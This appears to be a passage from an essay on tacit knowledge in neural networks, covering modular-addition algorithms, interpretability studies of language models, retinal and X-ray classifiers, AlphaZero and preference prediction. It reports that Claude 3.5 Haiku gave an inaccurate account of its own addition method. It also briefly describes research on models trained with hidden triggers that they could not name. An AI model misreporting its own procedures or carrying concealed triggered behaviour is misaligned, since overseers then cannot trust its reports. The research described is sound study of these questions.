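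Which procedure a network learned depended mainly on the strength of its attention. Attention is the part of a transformer that lets one input affect how the network handles another, and it can be used to multiply. Networks with strong attention tended to learn the clock, and those with weak attention the pizza. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers on circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

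In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that there are two methods. They examined Zhong and colleagues' own clock and pizza networks, looking at all the units for one value of k together, just before the middle layer's activations. In both networks, the pairs of numbers formed the same flat disc, which results from adding the two positions as the pizza does. After training hundreds more networks, they concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

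*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes what the networks share at a higher level. The Chinese remainder theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 35 that leaves 3 when divided by 5 and 2 when divided by 7 is 23. Each group of units in a network similarly narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and several groups together leave only one.

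So whether the clock and the pizza are two procedures or one depends partly on how finely one describes them, which is the same difficulty that the non-uniqueness results raised for interventions in general. Either way, correct answers do not determine the procedure, even when they are correct for every possible input. A network that has memorised its training pairs and one that uses waves agree on all those pairs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that networks which receive the two numbers side by side, without first adding their positions, form a ring-shaped surface instead of a disc.

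### Whether either network grasps addition

On an ability-based account, a clock network and a pizza network grasp modular addition equally well, since they give the same answer for every possible input. A model-based account could distinguish them, but it isn't clear that it should. One child may add on her fingers and another by moving along a number line, and a teacher would normally say that both can add. Differences in procedure seem to matter for grasp when they affect what else the learner could do, and both networks arrange the numbers in a way that reflects how the numbers combine.

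Both also lack the same things, one of which follows from the task itself. The addition table for seven hours stays correct if every number in it is doubled, starting again at 0 after 6 as before. For example, 5 + 4 = 2 becomes 3 + 1 = 4. Since the symbols are arbitrary, nothing in the training distinguishes the number 1 from the number 2. The network can learn how the symbols combine but not that 1 is a single thing and 2 is a pair, so it cannot have the ordinary concept of a number as an answer to "how many?". It may have a concept of a cycle with 113 places, but it uses that concept only for sums.

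Recovering the procedure doesn't show that the network grasps addition, because someone could evaluate the cosines without knowing that they had anything to do with adding, just as a clerk could file the forms beginning with 7 without knowing what the 7 means.

The recovery also depended on people who already knew about waves and circles. Earlier analyses of modular multiplication had found a confusing mixture of all possible frequencies and suggested a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the confusion came from using a tool suited to addition. On a seven-hour clock, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying two of them amounts to adding their exponents. For example, 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁹, which equals 3³, or 6, because the powers repeat every six steps. Once the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, only a few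 frequencies were left. A failure to find a procedure in the retina classifier might similarly reflect the concepts that people bring to it.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

A language model, unlike a network that does only modular addition, can be asked how it adds. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. They replaced parts of the model with a stand-in made of more interpretable features, followed how those features affected one another, and checked the main steps by changing features in the original model.

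The model computed the sum along parallel paths. One estimated its rough size, at about 92. Another worked out the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95. The last-digit features were also active outside written sums, when the model had to predict the year in which a volume of a journal appeared, which takes the same addition.

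When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it gave the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, then add the tens. Nothing in the computation they had traced corresponded to carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but had to learn to do addition in its own way because its training text does not describe how a network can do it.

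The explanation is a sound procedure for adding, but it isn't the one the model used. A chicken sexer who says that he simply knew at least doesn't give a false explanation. But people sometimes do. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. They explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and nearly all denied that the position could have mattered. We don't conclude that these shoppers lacked the concept of a stocking, because a false account of one's own procedure is evidence about self-knowledge and only indirectly about grasp.

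Other language models may add in a less orderly way. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that several models relied on many units that each applied a simple rule of thumb. One unit might be active when the result falls in a certain range, another when one of the numbers ends in a certain digit, and each makes some answers a little more likely. No single rule gives the sum, but enough of them combined usually do. When the researchers switched off the units relevant to a given problem, the models' accuracy on it fell.

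Yet Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) studied some of the same models and reported that the models place numbers on a helix, a circle stretched along a line, and add them much as the clock does. The two accounts may be compatible, since a unit that follows a wave can also be described as applying a rule about last digits. If so, whether researchers call the procedure "a bag of tricks" or "a method" depends partly on whether they describe the units one by one or together. Neither study suggests that these models add by carrying digits from one column to the next.

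### Rules that models learn from instances

A model can sometimes state in words what it has learned from examples, even though the model above gave a wrong account of addition. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on pairs of inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, such as one that adds 5, without giving its definition. Afterwards, with no examples in the prompt, the models could often write down a definition of the function and work out what input would produce a given output. In another task, a model was trained only on the distances between a city with a code name and various known cities. It could then say that the city was Paris and answer questions about it, such as what country it was in.

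The models could sometimes state a rule they had learned only from instances, which the people in Reber's experiments did not manage. Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable, particularly for smaller models and more complicated rules, and GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4. A model could therefore predict a function's outputs well and still fail to define it, just as people commonly have skills they can't reduce to a formula.

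Jan Betley and colleagues found something similar for tendencies in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on choices between gambles where the right answer was always the riskier option. The examples did not contain words such as "risk", yet when asked to describe itself, the trained model used terms like "bold" and rated its appetite for risk as high. A model trained to write insecure code described its code as less secure.

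Betley and colleagues also trained models to behave differently when a particular trigger was in the prompt. These models could to some extent detect that their behaviour depended on something unusual, but by default they could not state the trigger. They connect this with a known weakness of language models, which often learn to get from A to B but not from B to A. Adding training examples in the reverse order helped.

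In later work, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose between options such as flats or holidays according to randomly chosen weights, for instance a high weight on ceiling height and a low one on noise. The models' reports of how heavily they weighted each factor agreed fairly well with their choices, and training them to report accurately on some decisions improved their reports on others. Random weights make this a good test because a model can't report them correctly by repeating what people usually care about. Claude's account of how it does addition, however, may only repeat what people usually say.

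Atticus Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a deflationary account of several of these results. They found that in many cases the further training mostly just added the same direction to the activations, whatever the prompt. If that direction already represented risk-taking, it would change both the model's choices and its description of itself, without the model having examined its choices and drawn a conclusion about them. This fits what happened with the strong students in the experiments by Burns and colleagues, where the labels drew on something the model could already do. It also suggests that a model could state a rule learned this way only if it already had the concepts needed to state it, so the method might fail for a cue that nobody has named.

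The rules these models give fit their behaviour, and can be correct even if the models compute the answers differently. Someone who says that a function adds 5 has not said how she adds 5. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation correctly identified the task as addition and was wrong only about the steps.

### Representations a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to separate the part of a model's internal state that it can report from the part it can't. They worked at Anthropic, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they asked which direction in a layer's activations would, on average, make the model more likely to produce that word at some point, now or later. The calculation starts from

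J = average of ∂h(final)/∂h(layer)

which records how a small change in that layer's activations changes those of the last layer. The average covers a thousand passages of text, so that it reflects a general readiness to use the word and not what one passage happens to call for. Combining J with the model's last step, which turns activations into scores for words, gives a direction for each word. The researchers can then list the words whose directions are most active at any moment.

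Often these words appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. To say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model has to identify the animal as a spider, and "spider" was on the list. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, replacing the hidden step produced the answer that matched the replacement 70% of the time. When another model, Claude Opus 4.5, calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the words for 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in that order through successive layers.

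The method looks for directions that lead to words, so we would expect them to affect what the model says. Comparing them with the rest of the activations is more informative. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of each concept into a part built from a few word directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6% or 7% of the representation's variance. Yet when the model had to think of, say, a sport and then name it, swapping this part for another item's put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5%.

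The model also uses information that it does not put into this reportable form. In one experiment, researchers gave it a Spanish passage and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the passage as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. It evidently distinguished the languages without relying on the word for either.

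Another passage had lines of about 46 characters. When the model continued the passage, it broke the lines in the right places, and no numbers appeared on the list. When asked for the line length, the model answered 46, and numbers appeared at twenty places in the prompt. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed that answer to 65 but did not change where the model broke its lines.

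The experiment most relevant to sorting removed the ten most active word directions at each point across a range of layers. Questions that required an unspoken step became almost impossible for the model, but it still classified the sentiment of a text and judged whether sentences were grammatical about as well as before. On the face of it, the model can sort without the representations it needs to reason about what it has sorted. If so, Brandom's distinction between labelling and describing would apply within a single system.

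To avoid blocking the model's answer, however, the researchers left in place any word that was among the ten likeliest outputs at that point. In a classification task, these would normally include the label itself. The label may therefore have stayed in reportable form, and the experiment shows that the model could reach it without other unspoken words. The passages in Spanish are better evidence, because there the researchers changed the relevant word and the sorting continued.

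### Objections, and the comparison with tacit knowledge

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures the reportable part only roughly. It finds directions for single words or pieces of words, and many concepts have no such word. When they swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across sixteen kinds of question, the answer changed as predicted in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked particularly badly for numbers. That could mean that the model handles small numbers without reportable representations, or that it has them and the method misses them. The same doubt applies whenever the method lists no words.

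Their division between deliberate and automatic tasks is also less independent of the word directions than it sounds, because they suggest treating a task as automatic if it does not depend on those directions. They admit that the result doesn't always match what people would expect. Since automatic tasks can do without the word directions by definition, the discovery is which tasks are automatic.

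The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness, in which information becomes reportable when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues say that the model shares some functions of such a workspace but not all of its architecture, since information passes through the layers once rather than circulating as it does in the brain. They take no position on whether the model experiences anything. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) is a commentary by two neuroscientists who helped to develop the theory. They wrote it after several exchanges with Anthropic, while the work was still changing, partly in response to their questions. Their scrutiny is useful, but it is different from another laboratory repeating the experiments.

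The human distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge applies to Claude in one respect. People can state their explicit knowledge and use it for many purposes, and in Claude the same small part of the activations seems to support both abilities. When Claude only breaks lines in the right place or continues a text in the right language, it relies on something that supports neither.

A radiologist who senses after half a second that something is wrong with a mammogram usually can't say what she noticed, even when asked. But the model could report its count of the characters as soon as a question required it. A representation that a model hasn't reported may therefore be one that no question has yet required, so the lack of a report is poor evidence that the model can't put it into words.

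The content that becomes reportable is usually a result, such as "spider", "21" or "46". None of these experiments shows a model reporting how it got from 4 and 17 to 21, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of that kind of step was wrong. A person who adds 4 and 17 at a glance may be no better at saying how she did it, but she can check her answer by working through the school method on paper. A language model can also write out the steps, and Gurnee and colleagues found that doing so made its mathematics much less vulnerable to the removal of the word directions. The model then follows the written procedure, at least in part, even if that procedure did not produce its first answer.

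## Putting a classifier's skill into words and teaching it to people

Even if a classifier can't output an explanation of how it sorts, people may be able to find its cues and learn to use them. Delavari and colleagues tried this with a classifier that predicts a person's sex from a photograph of the retina. They took a network that already sorted everyday pictures and trained it further on 3,306 photographs, using only healthy eyes so that it could not rely on illnesses that are more common in one sex. Its area under the curve was 0.66 in one collection of photographs and 0.73 in another. A second network, trained on shuffled labels, did no better than guessing.

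The researchers then made two kinds of pictures from the network. Heat maps marked the areas that contributed most to its predictions, mainly the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. For the second kind, they altered photographs step by step to raise the network's score for one sex. Photographs altered towards "male" gained thick tubes that looked like blood vessels, and their optic discs became sharper. The discs faded in photographs altered towards "female".

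Such pictures are open to interpretation, so Delavari and colleagues used them only as a source of ideas. They wrote down 14 hypotheses about measurable differences, for example that men's vessels have more branches. By their count, nine held up in 100 photographs that the network had never seen, and five of those nine held up again in another 400. The table gives the average difference between the sexes, in standard deviations, for those five hypotheses and for one that did not hold up.

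| Measurement | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| More branch points in men's vessels | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| More branches | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| Greater total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| More vessels in the upper quarter nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Darker area around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Larger optic disc (failed) | 0.71 | 0.12 |

All the differences shrank in the second set. The second set was needed because picking the measurements that look best in a small sample tends to favour those that chance has exaggerated.

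Finally, the researchers taught the cues to the 26 ophthalmologists and 31 other people who had been guessing. In a lesson of about 15 minutes, they saw an illustrated presentation and then practiced on 50 pairs with feedback. Before and after the lesson, everyone looked at 100 pairs of photographs and chose the man's from each pair. The ophthalmologists' accuracy rose from 51.6% to 65.9% and the others' from 52.0% to 66.2%, so years of examining retinas gave the doctors no advantage.

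As with the bead in day-old chicks, the hard part seems to have been finding the cue. The chick study included a group that received no instruction, but in this one everyone received both the description and the practice, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the description.

### How much the recovered cues explain

The cues in the table are weak. In the larger set, men's vessels had 349 branch points on average and women's had 333, but people of the same sex commonly differed from their average by more than 50. If a measurement follows a bell curve in both sexes and the averages differ by d standard deviations, choosing the photograph with the higher value finds the man with probability

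P = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For branch points, d is 0.30 and P is about 58%. If all five cues were independent, one could combine them into a single difference of

d = √(0.30² + 0.27² + 0.21² + 0.19² + 0.24²) = 0.55

which gives about 65%. They are not independent, since vessels with more branches also have more branch points, so the true figure is probably lower. Yet people got 66% after the lesson. They may have picked up something further from the feedback, or the test pairs may have been easier than average.

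Delavari and colleagues point out that people became about as accurate as the network, which would fit with people having learned everything the researchers extracted from it. But two sorters can be equally accurate while using different cues. The altered photographs are some evidence that the network responds to vessels. Nobody tested whether it responds to the number of branches, for example by editing a few branches out of a photograph and checking the network's score. The network helped people discover the five cues, which are facts about eyes, but this falls short of recovering the network's procedure.

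They also don't explain most of the skill of better networks. Poplin and colleagues' network, which scored 0.97, learned from hundreds of times as many photographs and may well use cues that this one never learned. Delavari and colleagues also describe a study by Yamashita and others, who compared about 40 measurements of the eye and classified 77.9% of patients correctly by combining them. Korot and colleagues' network got 86.5% right, though with different patients. Yamashita's team used clinical knowledge to choose its measurements and did not correct for testing so many at once, so some of the differences it found may be due to chance.

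The missing cues may lie in the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. Korot and colleagues found that their network correctly classified 85.4% of healthy eyes from the eye hospital, but only 69.4% of eyes with a diseased fovea. Delavari and colleagues tested one measurement of the fovea, but it failed on the larger set. In their first 100 photographs, the vessels also covered significantly more of the macula, the area around the fovea, in men than in women, but they do not list this among the measurements they tested again.

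### Race in X-rays

Researchers at first could not find even a partial set of cues for another skill of this kind. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest and other X-rays. The networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on the measure used for the retina classifiers, even at hospitals that had supplied none of the training images. Radiologists generally believe that race cannot be identified from X-rays.

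Gichoya and colleagues tested the obvious explanations one at a time. Body-mass index predicted race with a score of only 0.55, the patients' diagnoses with at most 0.61, and a model combining age, sex, disease and build with 0.65. The networks still did well when the researchers removed the brightest parts of the image, where bone shows up, or filtered it until a person could see no anatomy. In most cases, the networks did nearly as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. The researchers could not identify anything in the images that explained how the networks predicted race.

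William Lotter reported in 2024 that the technical settings for taking and processing chest X-rays influence the predictions of networks that predict race from them. A difference in overall contrast, for example, would be present in each ninth of a picture, which might be why the search for a part of the body that revealed race failed. These settings are unlikely to fully explain the predictions, because Gichoya and colleagues' networks also did well on pictures from a single machine, although exposure can vary from patient to patient even there.

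*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks accurately predicted age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, including at other hospitals. Their predictions of race were less accurate and carried over poorly to other hospitals, and the experiments suggested that the networks were inferring race from other characteristics that tend to differ between the groups. This doesn't refute the X-ray results, which did carry over, but it shows how a network can appear to recognise race even if the heart shows no sign of it.

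Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct that depends on how people see themselves and how others see them. Nothing inside a chest could make someone a member of a race in that sense. The network can only use something that correlates with the answers patients give on a form, so however high its score, it is sorting by a sign of race. A radiologist who learned to read the same sign from the contrast of the film could also sort the patients, but would have learned about X-ray machines rather than about race.

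### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Doctors already had words for the retinal cues, such as "vessel" and "branch". Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that people might not have. They studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring lines of play and comparing them. The researchers recorded its activations along the line it preferred in a position and along lines it rejected. They then searched for a direction v, with as few non-zero numbers as possible, such that

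v · h(preferred) > v · h(rejected)

across many positions, where h stands for the activations. A direction that satisfies this condition is a candidate for something AlphaZero values in a position. It resembles a concept activation vector, except that nobody has to collect labelled examples of a named concept first.

Many such directions would be of no use to a chess player, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways. They compared the activations from AlphaZero's own games with those from human games, and kept directions that the human games accounted for less well. They also tested whether a concept could be taught, because a person was unlikely to learn a concept from examples if another version of the program could not. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions in which the concept was prominent, then checked whether it chose the stronger version's moves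 more often in new positions of the same kind.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions, and finally tackled new positions built on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues report that all four improved, and conclude that AlphaZero may have chess knowledge that people lack but can learn.

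The study had only four grandmasters and no comparison group that studied strong moves unrelated to the concepts. The grandmasters might have learned a more general lesson, such as that AlphaZero tends to choose moves a human would dismiss as too slow or too risky. That would have helped them in the last round, where they succeeded by finding AlphaZero's move. A comparison group would show whether the particular concepts mattered.

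If they did, the teaching worked without a definition. The grandmasters learned from positions and moves, much as professional chicken sexers learned from live birds and an expert's verdicts. But the grandmasters could also draw on many related concepts about attack, defence and space, to a greater extent than the sexers' pupils or the retina network could. A grandmaster who sees the point of a strange move can say what it prepares and when it would fail, which is a good part of what Brandom asks for.

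### What written criteria leave out

A skill can also be hard to put into words even when people have plenty of words for it. Editors have written books about what makes a good story, yet a trained network may predict which stories readers prefer more accurately than any list of criteria does. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in accuracy in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They collected 317 million judgments that people had made about 2.8 million texts in ordinary life, including votes on jokes, prizes for academic papers and decisions to accept a change to a program. From these they created 42 tasks in seven fields, each requiring a prediction of which texts people preferred.

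For each task they compared three kinds of predictor. The most restricted one could use only computer programs that check a text, for example whether a piece of code passes its tests. The next could also use written criteria, such as "no stumbles read aloud", which a language model applied to each text. The third was a language model trained directly on the texts and people's choices. To say how much of the third predictor's success the criteria could match, the researchers measured both from the level of guessing:

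share captured = (score with criteria − 0.5) / (score of full model − 0.5)

For votes on short stories on Reddit, the criteria scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792. Measured from a baseline of 0.5, the criteria therefore achieved 0.165/0.292, or 57%, of the full model's gain, leaving a gap of 43%.

| Field | Preference that programs and written criteria miss |
|---|---|
| Software | At most 15% overall, but 8% to 28% in single tasks |
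| Mathematics | At most 15% overall, but 8% to 26% in single tasks |
| Law and journalism | At most 15% |
| Humour | About 15% for votes on jokes |
| Creative writing and peer review | 34% to 39% |

The study's introduction groups humour with creative writing and peer review as fields in which the criteria capture between 61% and 85% of the preference. The 85% must belong to humour, because a gap of 34% to 39% puts the other two fields between 61% and 66%. This agrees with the result for jokes. Programs capture only about a third as much of the preference in humour as the written criteria do. Spangher and colleagues had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to describe.

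One of the best criteria for jokes was how likely people were to share them. This criterion is short, but applying it requires knowing what people find funny enough to share, which the language model had learned from its training text. Spangher and colleagues accept that what counts as articulable depends on the reader. Part of the skill the criteria seem to capture may therefore lie in the judge who applies them.

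The full model could have an unfair advantage if it used cues unrelated to quality, such as signs of the time of day a story was posted. Correcting for these lowered its score on the Reddit stories towards 0.73. Adding more criteria didn't close the remaining gap. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the criteria's score from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers estimated that further searching would raise it only to 0.668. Better judges and other ways of combining the criteria made little difference.

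Two people read texts that scored much higher under the full model than under the criteria. They found that many were clearly written, surprising or new. They could name these qualities but often found it hard to describe them further. The gap between the full model and the criteria was larger where crowds had voted than where experts had chosen a few winners. In creative writing, there was no gap for lists of the best stories.

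Spangher and colleagues explicitly do not call the gap tacit knowledge. They have ruled out a number of other explanations, but that doesn't show that the full model has learned what readers know and cannot say. A model that predicts votes well may also have learned what gets votes, including habits of the crowd that few readers would give as a reason for liking a story.

### Language models as interpreters of experts

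In Spangher and colleagues' study, language models proposed many of the criteria after seeing which texts people had chosen. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea for teaching. It uses a collection of conversations between tutors and children who had made a mistake in mathematics, such as answering 99 when asked for 6 times 9 plus 2. Each mistake comes with a novice tutor's reply and what an expert teacher would have said instead.

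Cho and colleagues gave these conversations to GPT-4o and had it write out the steps that the experts seemed to follow. They compared these with three steps that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing expert teachers. People who had never tutored mathematics received one kind of guidance or none, then wrote replies to new mistakes. Each of the five groups had between 85 and 99 people after exclusions. GPT-4o's steps brought the novices' scores closer to the experts' than the steps from the interviews did.

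The result suggests that an expert's inability to explain a skill is weak evidence that nobody can explain it. Carlson's circle around the bead also supported this, but he knew where to look. Here the explanation came from a system that had access only to what the experts wrote.

These results call for caution. GPT-4o also scored the replies for how useful, caring and human they sounded, and it might give higher scores to replies that follow its own advice. Cho and colleagues compared its scores with those of experienced tutors on 40 conversations. The tutors agreed well with one another about usefulness and less well about how human a reply sounded. The improvement was also mainly in how the tutors phrased things, and nobody tested whether the children would have learned more. Finally, the interviewed experts had to fit their knowledge into three steps, while GPT-4o did not always have to.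 The researchers list a flexible format among the conditions for success.

### Whether some skills have no rules

When nobody has managed to state the rules behind a skill, the rules may be undiscovered, too long to use, or nonexistent. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that they don't exist. If human-readable rules described everything a language model does, they would amount to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing down what they said. But expert systems have turned out much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such set of rules exists and that the models' valuable abilities are the ones rules leave out.

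The argument generalizes too quickly from the expert systems people built to all possible ones. Those systems were weak because they contained only the rules that specialists could state and engineers had time to enter. A system with a billion rules, or with better ones, might not be as weak.

Cheng also argues that separate if-then rules, however many there are, cannot capture a skill whose variables depend on one another. In an old Chinese story, for example, a cook carves an ox so well that his knife never grows dull. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones and the force of the cut, and each of these depends on the others.

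But a single formula often relates quantities that all vary together, as the trigonometric rule in the modular-addition networks does. Before researchers found that rule, those networks looked as unexplainable as any other. A language model also runs on a digital computer, which stores every weight with limited precision and carries out one separate step after another, so a list of discrete instructions does capture its skill completely, even though people can't use the list. Cheng similarly concedes that in theory a thick enough manual could describe everything the cook does, which makes the obstacle one of length after all. Cheng also reports Harry Collins's similar explanation of cycling, that physics could supply the rules but no cyclist could calculate fast enough to follow them.

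Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, propose two kinds of tacit knowledge. One kind stays unstated only until somebody asks the right question. The other is lost when it is stated, like the skill of Polanyi's pianist, who falters when he attends to his fingers. They derive the second kind from a computer memory they designed, in which making every step traceable removes the preferences that rank one path above another. This does not establish whether anything similar happens in a brain or an ordinary neural network. The pianist is also weak evidence for knowledge that cannot be stated, because although he can't play and supervise his fingers at once, a listener with a slow-motion film could describe his fingering without disturbing him.

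The best evidence for Cheng's side is how little Spangher and colleagues gained by adding criteria. If the rules for a good story were merely numerous, one might expect the score to keep rising slowly as the list grew. But their estimate of what a longer search would find assumes that the search finds criteria roughly in order of importance. The estimate could miss a valuable criterion that the search methods were unlikely to propose, and such criteria exist in other fields. Before Biederman learned of the bead, for example, he could have shown that his list of cues had stopped improving.

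So the claim that a skill has no rules goes beyond the evidence. In many cases, though, the rules may be so long that finding them would teach nobody anything. A doctor can use the fact that men's retinas tend to have more branching vessels because she already knows what a vessel is and can see one. If the better networks rely on a faint pattern for which nobody has a concept, she would have to learn the concept before a description of the pattern could help her, and the only way to teach it might be to show her a great many retinas.
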